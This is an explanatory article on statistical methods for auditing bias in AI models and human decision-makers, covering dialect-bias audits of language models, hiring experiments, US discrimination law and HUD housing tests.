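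At the 23 companies with the strongest evidence of discrimination, at least 20% of jobs involved discrimination. A biased employer can still have many jobs with no measurable gap, for example because the vacancy had already been filled and nobody received a call. An audit of a model has the same problem when a CV is so weak that the model always gives it the lowest rating.

Across companies, the racial gap had a mean of 2.1 points and a standard deviation of 1.9, which implies that at least 55% of companies discriminated. A separate estimate based on the distribution of p-values put the minimum at 61%, only slightly higher than the minimum calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

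The average effect size is a much poorer guide to how widespread a disparity is when discrimination runs in both directions. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) reanalysed three hiring experiments, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. They treated each job as having a separate chance of calling back applicants from each of two groups, either White and Black applicants or men and women. They then searched for the distribution of these chances that fitted the observed callbacks with as few discriminating jobs as possible. This method needs at least two applications from each group per job to measure how much the true gaps vary.

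The table shows the average gap and the standard deviation of the true gaps in percentage points, followed by the minimum from the simple formula and the minimums that Kline and Walters found for each direction. The first group in each row received more callbacks on average.

| Experiment | Average gap | Standard deviation | Simple minimum for first group | Jobs favouring first group | Jobs favouring second group |
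|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, White and Black names | 3.1 | 8.2 | 13% | at least 13% | at least 0% |
| US graduates, White and Black names | 2.3 | 10.2 | 5% | at least 17% | at least 15% |
| Mexico City, women and men | 2.5 | 17.9 | 2% | at least 19% | at least 9% |

In Boston and Chicago, the simple formula does as well as the more elaborate method. In Mexico City, it puts the minimum share of jobs that favoured women at 2%, when the actual minimum was 19%. Jobs that favoured men lowered the mean and raised the standard deviation, both of which reduce d. The 15% figure for jobs that appeared to favour Black graduates is less certain, because a test could not rule out a true minimum of zero (p = 0.12).

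The Boston and Chicago data also show why an auditor should not simply count unequal outcomes. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's tabulation, 8.4% of employers treated White-sounding names better and 3.5% treated Black-sounding names better. Kline and Walters found that the callbacks are consistent with no job favouring Black names, so chance could account for all of the 3.5%. Yet they also found that at least 13% of jobs favoured White names, which is more than 8.4%, because the count misses discriminating employers that happened to treat all four applicants equally. At least 4% of the jobs that called nobody discriminated, as did at least 21% of those that called all four.

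### Why extreme items need a second test

An auditor who finds that a few CVs account for most of a gap will want to examine those CVs. But the CVs with the largest differences in one round are partly the ones with the most extreme noise, and noise will not repeat. When effects and noise are both normally distributed, the expected difference in a second round is:

M + r × (first difference − M)

where r is the real share of the variance, meaning the covariance between rounds divided by the variance within a round. In the audit with a mean of 0.4 and a real share of a quarter, a CV with a first difference of +4 has an expected second difference of 1.3. An auditor who published the first figure would exaggerate the effect on that CV about threefold.

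Kline and colleagues collected their data in five waves and compared each company's racial gap in one wave with its average gap in the other four. When the average gap was one point larger, the gap in the remaining wave was only 0.36 points larger on average. For gender, the figure was 0.46. Some companies discriminated persistently, but a company's record in four waves overstated how unusual it was.

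The remedy is to choose the extreme items in one round and measure them in another, using fresh samples. The same applies to measures of concentration. If the auditor ranks and measures pairs on the same data, leaving out the top tenth will lower the average gap by about 18% even when the gaps are pure normal noise.

Measuring a single item accurately takes many more runs than estimating how much items vary. Two rounds over thousands of CVs can give a good estimate of the covariance because the errors average out across CVs, but an estimate for one CV can use only that CV's runs. In Wang's comparison of coding models, the standard error from noise is six times the standard error from real variation, so it takes 36 runs to make them equal. Wang concludes that with this much noise, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal.

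Kline and Walters reached a similar conclusion about employers. In a statistical model they fitted to the experiment with US graduates, 17% of employers discriminated. With ten applications per job, a regulator could correctly identify only 7–10% of those employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. An auditor of an AI model, by contrast, can rerun it on a suspicious CV hundreds of times.

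### Estimating each item and the average together

When hundreds of runs per item are too expensive, an auditor can use a hierarchical model, which estimates both the effect on each item and the distribution of effects across all items. In the simplest version, the true effects follow a normal distribution, and the estimate for each item falls between its own observed difference and the overall mean, using the same formula as the expected second difference. This pull toward the mean, called shrinkage, is stronger for items with fewer runs.

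*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used a hierarchical model to check whether language models' explanations mention the facts that influenced their answers. The study took 30 deliberately ambiguous questions from a test of social bias, each about two people. GPT-4o rewrote each question, either removing a fact or swapping it between the two people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered each version 50 times.

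Matton and colleagues judged that comparing the answers to each question separately would give estimates that were too variable, because the samples were small. They instead fitted a single regression to all the questions. They assumed that similar facts, such as those about a person's identity, have effects of similar size across questions, but they let the direction of the effect differ between questions. This suits an audit in which opposite differences may cancel, because the regression can show that a group signal usually matters without assuming that it always helps the same group.

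One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the question was which man was incompetent. With the original wording, all three models nearly always answered that they could not tell. When the two men swapped incomes, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich. This runs against the usual stereotype about wealth and competence. Matton and colleagues found several other effects that ran against stereotypes and some that followed them. In an average of signed effects over the 30 questions, the two kinds would have offset each other.

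The results of a hierarchical model depend partly on the assumed distribution of effects. If a name has a large effect on ten CVs and none on the other 90, a model that assumes effects of similar size may understate the large effects and report small ones where there are none. Kline and colleagues compared two versions for the companies they studied. The version that assumed a normal distribution implied that about 12% of companies favoured Black applicants, although their tests had found no evidence that any did. It also shrank the estimates for the worst discriminators towards the average more than the flexible version, which allowed for a few companies with very large gaps and so treated extreme results as more likely to be real.

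Counting shrunken estimates would also give the wrong share of affected items, because shrinkage makes the estimates less spread out than the true effects. Take again the audit with a mean of 0.4 points and a real share of a quarter, and suppose that effects and noise are normally distributed. The name truly favours A by more than a point on 16% of CVs, but the raw differences exceed a point on 31% and the shrunken estimates on only 2%. The auditor has to estimate this share from the fitted distribution of true effects, which gives 16%.

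## What the two measures showed in an audit of dialect bias

Kondapally and colleagues reported Cohen's d and the counterfactual gap for the same ratings, so their audit shows what the gap adds. They asked three language models to rate tweets in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) and equivalent tweets in Standard American English (SAE). The models rated the AAVE versions worse on average for almost every trait. But the model with mostly weak d values also had the largest gaps, a combination that random variation in its ratings would produce.

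### From recorded voices to tweets

The audit builds on the matched-guise method, which sociolinguists use to study attitudes to speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge each speaker's traits. In the stricter version, the same person makes both recordings, so a difference between speakers' voices cannot explain a difference in the judgements.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to language models. They put a tweet in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective when the tweet was in AAVE and when it was in SAE. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 AAVE tweets with SAE translations. They also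 tested unrelated tweets in each dialect, because tweets in the two dialects also tend to differ in topic, and translation removes that difference.

The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top five were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of AAVE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases.

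These figures are averages over many tweets and prompts, so they show the direction of the bias but not how many tweets produce it. Hofmann and colleagues checked other explanations for the direction and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from SAE could adequately explain the results. They also found that individual features of AAVE, such as "finna" for the near future or "be" for habits, each evoked the stereotypes.

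### Twelve ratings for each tweet

Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs but asked the models to rate how strongly a tweet showed each of 12 traits, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). The traits form six opposing pairs, such as politeness and rudeness. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, so their scores help show how the measures behave but are weak evidence of how current systems treat dialect.

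Each model rated the tweets both one at a time and side by side with the other version. The researchers also tried both setups with the dialect named in the prompt. They ran every prompt five times at the models' default settings and took the most common score for each trait.

In one pair, the AAVE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite". The SAE version begins "He is upstairs right now" and ends "Night night." A model that saw the two side by side, without dialect labels, gave these scores:

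| Trait | SAE | AAVE | Signed difference (SAE − AAVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Determination | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Calmness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Politeness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sophistication | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Articulation | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Stupidity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laziness | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Aggression | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Rudeness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsophistication | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Incoherence | 2 | 5 | −3 |

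The model rated the AAVE version as less articulate, much less coherent and much less sophisticated, but no less intelligent or polite. It also rated the SAE version as slightly more aggressive. Besides changing the grammar, the translation corrected the spelling and split a run-on sentence into three, so some of the difference in coherence could come from punctuation. Kondapally and colleagues ran no control edit, such as an SAE tweet with "nite" and no full stops, to separate the effect of grammar from that of spelling and punctuation.

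### Tweets rated one at a time

When the models rated each tweet separately and without a dialect label, d favoured SAE on every trait in every model. Every difference was statistically significant except the one in LLaMA's ratings of determination. In all three models, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination.

The agreement across traits is weaker evidence than agreement across 12 separate experiments would be, because each reply contained all 12 scores and the opposing traits were often strongly correlated. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation between politeness and rudeness was about −0.86.

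LLaMA had weak effects (d below 0.5) on nine of the 12 traits but the largest counterfactual gaps, including 0.27 for incoherence, 0.26 for unsophistication, and 0.23 for both rudeness and politeness. Most gaps for the other two models were between 0.08 and 0.17. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that LLaMA is "especially sensitive to dialect variation" when it rates tweets one at a time.

They also report a third measure, Q, for differences too small to change a score. For each possible score on a trait, Q compares the probability that the model gives that score to the AAVE version with the probability that it gives it to the SAE version:

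Q = average over tweets of ln(P(score for AAVE version) / P(score for SAE version))

Suppose a model rates both versions 3 for intelligence, but with a probability of 0.9 for the SAE version and 0.6 for the AAVE version. The signed difference is zero, while ln(0.6/0.9) is −0.41. Q can therefore show that a model assigns a lower probability to the same rating for one dialect, which could matter in a system that ranks candidates by probability.

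Q keeps the sign of each difference, so opposite shifts cancel as they do in the mean difference. It also gives a lot of weight to unlikely scores. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the sum, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18.

The meaning of Q depends on the score it refers to. LLaMA had a Q of 0.62 for a politeness score of 2, which means that score was about 1.9 times as likely for AAVE tweets. A 2 indicates little politeness, so this result fits the stereotype, but Kondapally and colleagues list it among the results that run against stereotypes because it links AAVE to a politeness score. They make the same mistake with a Q of 0.50 for an articulation score of 1. A better example of a result against the stereotype is the Q of −1.10 for a stupidity score of 3, a score that was about a third as likely for AAVE tweets.

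### How much of LLaMA's gap could be noise

Comparing the gaps with noise requires knowing their units. Kondapally and colleagues call the gap "normalized", but their formula is the plain average of the absolute differences, which would be in rating points. The reported numbers can't be in rating points, because they are too small. By the formula d²/(1 + d²), a d of 0.69 means that at least 32% of pairs favour SAE. With whole-number scores, each of those pairs differs by at least one point, so the gap for that trait would have to be at least 0.32 points. The largest gap they name for any trait is 0.27.

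The most likely explanation is that they divided by 4, the distance between the ends of the scale. LLaMA's gaps of 0.23 to 0.27 would then be 0.92 to 1.08 points. According to the noise floor formula, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.82 to 0.96 points in each final score would produce gaps of that size even if dialect had no effect. The formula assumes normally distributed noise, so it is only approximate for whole-number ratings.

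That is a lot of noise for a score based on five runs, but LLaMA's scores varied a lot between runs. They were consistent across all five on only 5–27% of prompts, depending on the trait and dialect, compared with 17–39% for GPT-4.0-mini and 37–71% for DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that this instability partly drives their bias measures.

A simple example shows how much noise such figures could imply, if "consistent" means that all five runs gave the same score. Suppose LLaMA gives a tweet one score 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. All five runs will agree about 7% of the time. The majority vote will be the less likely score 41% of the time, so the votes for two equivalent tweets will differ 48% of the time. If the two scores are one point apart, the noise floor is 0.48 points, or 0.12 after dividing by 4. If they are two points apart, the rescaled floor is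 0.24, as large as the gaps for rudeness and politeness.

With a split of 77% to 23%, all five runs agree 27% of the time and the noise floor is only 0.04 or 0.08. LLaMA's consistency is therefore compatible with either a small or a very large noise floor. Repeating the five runs on the same tweets and comparing the two sets of votes would show which it is.

Noise can also explain why LLaMA had both weak d values and large gaps. Suppose dialect lowers every score by 0.4 points in two models, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one model and 0.95 in the other.

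| Standard deviation of the noise | Average effect of dialect | Paired d | Gap divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 points | 0.4 points | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 points | 0.4 points | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The noisier model has the smaller d and the larger gap, although dialect affects both models equally. A reader could easily mistake the noisier model for one with strong biases in opposite directions that cancel out on average. The conclusion that LLaMA was the most sensitive to dialect therefore needs a control for noise. The significance tests don't provide one, because Kondapally and colleagues tested whether the gaps were above zero, and noise alone would produce gaps above zero.

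The direction of the bias is much more certain, since chance favours each dialect equally often. For incoherence, LLaMA had a d above 0.5 and a gap of 0.27. If the differences were roughly normal, the average shift against AAVE was at least 0.6 points. The gap cannot be smaller than the average shift, so at least 0.15 of the 0.27 would remain without noise. For rudeness and politeness, d was below 0.5, and noise could account for more of the gap.

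The models were also less consistent on AAVE tweets than on SAE tweets. LLaMA's ratings of determination were consistent on 21% of SAE prompts and 5% of AAVE prompts, and DeepSeek-V3's ratings of intelligence were consistent on 71% and 56%, respectively. A less predictable rating is a difference in treatment, but the within-pair gap does not distinguish it from a shift in the typical rating.

LLaMA's refusals are another problem. When asked to rate tweets one at a time, it refused 42% of AAVE prompts and 39% of SAE prompts, often citing policies against judging or profiling people. If refused tweets got no score, between 19% and 58% of pairs had both scores, depending on how much the refusals overlapped. The refused tweets may well differ from the others in rudeness or aggression, so LLaMA's results may not apply to the full set. The other two models almost never refused.

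### Rating the two versions side by side

When the models received both versions together, d and the gap rose for most traits and models. DeepSeek-V3's d values rose by 52% on average, and it replaced LLaMA as the model with the largest gaps. The table shows the average signed differences in rating points, calculated from the published means.

| Trait | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
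|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | +0.81 | +0.64 | +1.48 |
| Sophistication | +0.58 | +0.61 | +0.95 |
| Politeness | +0.60 | +0.62 | +0.57 |
| Intelligence | +0.40 | +0.31 | +0.59 |
| Calmness | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.48 |
| Determination | +0.22 | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Unsophistication | −1.26 | −0.66 | −1.41 |
| Incoherence | −1.21 | +0.58 | −1.40 |
| Stupidity | −0.69 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| Laziness | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
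| Rudeness | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| Aggression | −0.34 | −1.08 | −0.51 |

Of the 36 differences, 35 favour SAE, meaning that they are positive on the first six traits or negative on the last six. The exception is that GPT-4.0-mini rated SAE tweets as more incoherent, which contradicts the paper's description of the results. The same model's aggression scores for SAE tweets have a reported mean of 1.20 and standard deviation of 1.08, which is impossible because scores from 1 to 5 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.87. GPT-4.0-mini's results deserve less weight than those of the other two models until someone checks the data.

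A higher d alone would not show that comparison increased the bias. When a model rates two tweets in one reply, any general harshness or leniency affects both scores and cancels out in the difference between them. This reduces the noise, which raises d even if the average effect stays the same. Less noise would also tend to lower the gaps, but they rose.

The average differences support the same conclusion for DeepSeek-V3. The largest gap in the one-at-a-time ratings was 0.27, or 1.08 points, and the average difference can't exceed the gap. In the side-by-side ratings, DeepSeek-V3's average differences were at least 1.40 points for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, so they must have been smaller in the one-at-a-time ratings. This would hold even if the researchers had divided the gaps by 5 instead of 4, which would make the largest gap 1.35 points.

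The evidence is weaker for LLaMA. It refused 11% of the side-by-side prompts, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Kondapally and colleagues also tested two other LLaMA versions and did not find consistently larger bias in side-by-side prompts that left out the dialect labels.

When the prompt named the dialects, d rose further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. But the labelled prompt always placed the SAE tweet first, and the paper reports no test with the order reversed. If a model tends to rate the second tweet lower, the results would reflect that tendency as well as any effect of dialect. The order of the tweets in the unlabelled prompts is unclear.

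Kondapally and colleagues present the effect of labels as contrary to earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models were more positive about African Americans when the question mentioned them openly. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about a group of people in general, while the later audit added the name of a dialect to a tweet already written in it. A model could describe African Americans favourably and still rate a tweet lower when it was labelled as AAVE.

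### Side-by-side comparison of other groups

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested how comparison affects bias about gender, race and religion. They adapted existing bias tests into two formats. In one, the model answered yes or no about a single group or stereotype. In the other, it had to choose between two. They presented the two options in both orders and collected 25 answers per prompt. Their measure, the parity gap, is the signed average preference, from −1 to 1.

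Across 19 open-weight models, preferences were usually stronger when the model had to choose. In scenarios where one person would receive a benefit, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender preference in its separate answers. When asked to choose, it picked the woman almost nine times in ten, a parity gap of 0.77. On another test, models overwhelmingly attributed toxic statements to men. The difference between separate and comparative questions disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to determine the right answer.

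The two parity gaps are not quite on the same scale. If a model would say yes to a woman 91% of the time and to a man 90% of the time, the parity gap for separate questions is 0.01. If the model has to choose between them, the same slight preference could lead it to choose the woman every time, which gives a gap of 1. Part of the increase may therefore come from forcing the model to choose. The dialect audit doesn't have this problem, because a model could give both tweets the same score.

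The effect also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in their main tests. When they asked for an immediate answer instead, the parity gap in the Llama 3.1 70B example fell from 0.77 to 0.24, and the differences between separate and comparative questions were generally smaller and less often significant. In the dialect audit, models were told to give scores without reasoning, so these weaker results are more comparable to the audit's than the main results are.

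When given a "prefer not to answer" option, most models used it more than 80% of the time when asked to choose who should benefit, but their remaining choices were often still skewed. Asking for a random choice also did not produce even results in most models.

By contrast, ranking barely changed the Black–White difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit. The results may differ because a name is a small part of a CV, while dialect runs through a whole tweet, and a model that compares two versions of the same tweet has little else to base a difference on. For the same reason, the dialect audit may overstate the effect of comparison in hiring, where employers rarely receive the same statement in two dialects.

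### Fine-tuning for equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from LLaMA by training it further to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the SAE version on its own. They chose the SAE scores because these were less negative, and say they do not regard SAE as the norm.

After training, d fell on about half of the traits in the one-at-a-time ratings. In the results section, d is lower for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence and higher for intelligence, articulation and several others. But the introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, so it is unclear which traits did. In the side-by-side ratings, d fell on four traits and rose on eight.

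Cohen's d is a poor measure of the effect of this kind of training. The training aims to make the two scores in each pair more alike, which should reduce both the average difference and the variation in the differences. If the variation shrinks by a larger proportion than the average, d rises. For example, if training cut the average difference from 0.4 to 0.2 points and the standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.4, d would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, even though the paired scores had become much closer. The within-pair gap measures what the training was meant to change, but the published comparison of the model before and after training relies on d.

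The held-out test set had only 173 pairs, so each d has a standard error of about 0.08 and small changes could be chance. The changes are also harder to interpret because refusals fell to 5.5% for AAVE prompts and 2.9% for SAE prompts, which means the trained model rated many tweets that the original had refused. Comparing the two models only on tweets that both rated would remove that effect.

### How many tweets the bias affects

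The gaps alone do not show how many pairs differ. LLaMA's gap of 0.23 for rudeness, or 0.92 points, could come from 92% of pairs differing by one point or from 23% differing by four.

Kondapally and colleagues also counted how often each dialect received each score. AAVE tweets received the lowest sophistication score 2,576 more times than SAE tweets when rated one at a time, and 4,211 more times when rated side by side. Both differences exceed the number of tweets, so the counts must combine different models, repeated runs or both. The counts show which scores shifted but not how many pairs changed.

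For some traits, d gives better information about breadth. The d values for articulation in the one-at-a-time ratings imply that at least 26–32% of pairs favoured SAE, depending on the model. The published means and standard deviations give a higher minimum for DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side ratings. Articulation scores there had standard deviations of 0.85 for SAE and 0.66 for AAVE. The standard deviation of the differences cannot exceed their sum, 1.51. The mean difference was 1.48, so paired d is at least 1.48/1.51, or 0.98, and at least 49% of pairs must favour SAE.

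Noise lowers d, so it doesn't undermine that minimum. An effect of presentation order could undermine it, and so could the changes to spelling and punctuation. Even so, the minimum is the audit's strongest evidence of a widespread difference, and it comes from the average and its spread rather than from the gap.

To make a similar claim about LLaMA, the researchers would need to publish the score from every run for both versions of each tweet, including refusals. If dialect affects a large share of tweets, the same tweets should show score gaps in the same direction in separate runs. Gaps of, say, two points or more should also be clearly more common between dialects than between two paraphrases in the same dialect.

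### A newer audit with a control

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It covers 17,479 tweets by AAVE speakers, more than eight times as many as the earlier audit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAVE. The back-translation serves as a control edit because it changes the wording but is meant to keep the dialect. Three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000 for meaning and naturalness.

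Six open-weight models labelled each version positive, negative or neutral. The first column of figures in the table shows how often the label differed between the original tweet and its SAE translation. The second gives an estimate of how often it differed between the original and the back-translation. Dividing the rate at which all three labels agreed by the rate at which the SAE label agreed when the two AAVE labels did gives the rate at which the AAVE labels agreed. Subtracting that from one gives the estimate, which is approximate because the divisor covers only tweets whose back-translations the native speakers judged natural.

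| Model | Label differs between AAVE and SAE | Label differs between two AAVE versions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 15% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral | 21% | 8% |
| Phi-3 | 22% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 47% |

For the first four models, translation into SAE changed the label 12 to 18 percentage points more often than back-translation, which kept the dialect the same. For the other two, translation into SAE changed the label more than twice as often as it did for the first four, but back-translation changed it almost as often. Without the back-translation control, these two models would appear by far the most sensitive to dialect.

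The paper draws a different conclusion from the tweets whose two AAVE versions received the same label. Llama-3.1-70B still gave 48% of these a different label in SAE, and the paper attributes most of this to dialect. But two AAVE labels can agree by chance. A model that ignored the tweet and randomly picked one label 60% of the time, another 35% and the third 5% would label the AAVE and SAE versions differently 52% of the time. Among tweets where its two AAVE labels agreed, the SAE label would still differ 47% of the time. Those figures are close to Llama's, so selecting tweets with matching AAVE labels does not remove random variation.

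The control is limited for the other four models too, because a back-translation may change fewer words than a translation into SAE. Some of the extra label changes would then come from the size of the edit. The agreement rates also don't show whether the AAVE versions received more negative labels. Checking that would require the signed differences.

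## Whether differences in opposite directions count as bias

An auditor might find that swapping names changes 7% of a model's hiring decisions, half in favour of White-named candidates and half in favour of Black-named ones. GPT-5.4-mini's results in the audit by Gao and colleagues look much like this. Repeat runs and control edits can show whether the names caused the changes or the model is merely unreliable. If the names did cause them, these tests cannot settle whether the model should count as fair, since the changes balance out, or as unfair to candidates in both groups.

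### Groups and individuals

People who judge fairness by groups can point out that neither group loses. Much of the harm from discrimination builds up over time, as people who do slightly worse in every job search and flat viewing end up much worse off. When differences favour each group equally often, they do not add up in this way for either group as a whole.

Differences in opposite directions can cancel out or add up for one applicant, depending on what determines the direction. If the model favours Black names for some jobs and White names for others, whatever the CV, someone who applies for many jobs will gain about as many interviews from their name as they lose. If the direction depends on the CV, the same applicant may lose out every time. An auditor can find out by submitting each CV for many jobs under both names and checking whether the model mostly favours the same one.

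An average of zero can also hide disadvantages to whole groups. Suppose a model raises women's chances by 10 percentage points for nursing jobs and lowers them by 10 points for engineering jobs. An audit with equal numbers of nursing and engineering jobs would find no average difference, even though the model disadvantages women in engineering and men in nursing. Most people who think in terms of groups would call that bias. As an auditor divides the jobs more finely, the group view gets closer to the individual view, in which every case counts separately.

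### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law reflects both views. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, without a sufficient business reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both, and a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent.

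Disparate treatment is closer to the individual view. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine doubles its liability. The employer may treat men and women equally as groups, but each person lost a job partly because of sex. By the same logic, an employer who rejected some applicants for having Black names and others for having White names could not defend the practice by showing that the numbers balanced. The law is less clear when an employer did not know that its software reacted to names, because disparate treatment normally requires intent.

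Disparate impact analysis starts from group selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, which fails. GPT-5.4-mini passes with a ratio above 0.99, and GPT-3.5-turbo passes with about 0.98 even though it clearly favored White names. The ratio is little guide to how names affect individual decisions. If a model calls back 78% of each group, a name could change as many as 44% of decisions, 22% in each direction, and the ratio would still be 1.

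Balanced totals are not always a defence against a disparate-impact claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80% of White candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because Black candidates who failed it had lost their chance of promotion. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, which an executive order does not repeal.

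### Gross and net measures in housing tests

The same question arises with the gross and net measures used in housing tests. HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* reports both for 1,152 rental tests from 2000. In each test, a Black and a White tester with similar finances and family circumstances asked about the same advertised home.

| Aspect of the visit | White tester favoured (gross) | Black tester favoured | Difference (net) |
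|---|---|---|---|
| Whole visit | 49.0% | 41.1% | 7.9 points |
| Inspecting homes | 27.5% | 19.2% | 8.3 points |
| Rental incentives | 9.2% | 6.5% | 2.7 points |
| Application fee | 10.7% | 14.5% | −3.8 points |
| All housing costs | 21.4% | 22.7% | −1.3 points |

The gross measure includes chance differences, such as when the second tester meets an agent who does not know about some vacancies. The net measure removes chance only if chance favours each tester equally often and agents never deliberately favour minority testers. HUD doubts the second assumption. A landlord from a minority group may prefer tenants of the same race, and an agent may steer White customers away from minority neighbourhoods. Pitingolo and Ross also warn that such steering makes the net measure too small.

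In simplified form:

gross = discrimination against minority testers + chance

net = discrimination against minority testers − discrimination in their favour

The figures for the whole visit could mean that agents discriminated against Black testers in about 8% of tests and never in their favour, while chance favoured the Black tester in 41% and the White tester in another 41%. They could equally mean that agents discriminated against Black testers in 28% of tests and in their favour in 20%, while chance favoured each in 21%. HUD therefore treats the gross measure as an upper limit on discrimination and the net measure as a lower limit. The upper limit is not strict, because chance can also hide discrimination. For example, an agent who would have turned away a Black tester may have no flats left when the White tester arrives.

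Housing costs show that the offsetting differences are not all noise. Agents more often offered incentives to only the White tester than to only the Black tester, and more often told only the White tester about an application fee. Both differences were statistically significant, but the net measure for all housing costs was not. In tests with Hispanic testers, agents similarly tended to quote non-Hispanic White testers lower rents but ask them for application fees more often, and the overall difference was again not significant.

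The choice of measure also affects conclusions about change over time. For homebuyers, the net measure for information about available homes fell by 13.3 points between 1989 and 2000. It fell because the share of tests that favoured Black buyers rose by 15.6 points, while the share that favoured White buyers rose by only 2.3. If every test that favoured a Black buyer was due to chance, discrimination fell sharply while agents became more erratic. But if many of those tests reflected steering or preference, agents may have discriminated against Black buyers as often as before.

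HUD's summary emphasises that agents "consistently" favoured White renters over Black ones in 21.6% of tests, meaning that the White tester did better on at least one aspect of the visit and the Black tester on none. But agents consistently favoured the Black tester in 19.2% of tests, and the difference was not significant. HUD argues that chance is unlikely to produce consistent treatment. If so, agents systematically favoured Black renters almost as often as White ones. The argument is weak, though, because a single chance difference makes a test "consistent" if the testers are treated equally on everything else.

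### Adding a third tester

HUD sent three testers to some agents in Baltimore and Miami to measure random differences in treatment directly. A White tester went first and two minority testers followed, or the other way round. Race could not explain differences in how an agent treated the two testers of the same race, so those differences served as a baseline.

Agents invited only the Black tester to complete a rental application in 29.6% of Black–White pairs, but treated same-race testers differently in only 9.9% of pairs. This suggests that they sometimes favoured Black renters on purpose. The pattern reversed when testers asked whether the advertised home was available: the Black tester did better in 5.6% of Black–White pairs, while same-race testers got different answers in 15.5% of pairs. HUD suggests that agents may take more care to be consistent when customers of different races visit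 in quick succession. If so, same-race tests would overstate how often chance produces differences in mixed-race tests.

In a later report, HUD concluded that "most, if not all" minority-favoured treatment is random, but called the finding preliminary because the sample was small. HUD's comparison with same-race testers is also flawed, because its formula counts their differences in both directions but minority-favoured treatment in only one. If chance were the only cause, same-race differences should be about twice as common as minority-favoured treatment. They are that common in only three of the 16 combinations of treatment, market and minority group in the published tables. If the tables follow the formula, the tests are better evidence of systematic treatment in favour of minorities than HUD's conclusion implies, although each figure comes from only about 70 tests.

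Researchers at the National Research Council's workshop on these studies concluded that the gross measure would be the right measure of disparate treatment if testers were perfectly matched and met identical circumstances. An audit of a model with enough repeat runs comes close to those conditions.

### Employers who favour different groups

Hiring experiments have also found real differences that offset each other. Some of the large US companies that Kline and colleagues tested favoured men and others favoured women, and these gaps balanced out overall, whereas the racial gaps were mostly in the same direction. Kline and Walters's reanalysis of a Mexico City experiment also found some jobs that favoured women and some that favoured men.

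The average therefore summarises racial discrimination reasonably well in the US experiment, but it would not show the gender discrimination at all. A company that favours men cannot defend itself by pointing to another that favours women. A woman rejected by the first company can at least apply to the second, but if both use the same model and it rates her CV lower because of her name, she faces the same disadvantage at each.

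### Two audits of hiring software

Two studies from August 2026 examine how group results relate to individual decisions. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 100 fictional CVs for each of five jobs. They then made nine more versions of each CV, with different combinations of sex, age, ethnic origin, distance from work, languages and disability. A matching system ranked the 100 CVs in each version and shortlisted the top ten.

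All nine versions passed the study's four-fifths test, with ratios from 0.84 to 0.92. But the CVs in one version, which described older women with a disability, moved an average of 5.33 places from their original rank, exceeding the rank-stability limit of five. The researchers conclude that an audit based only on scores or shortlists would have missed this.

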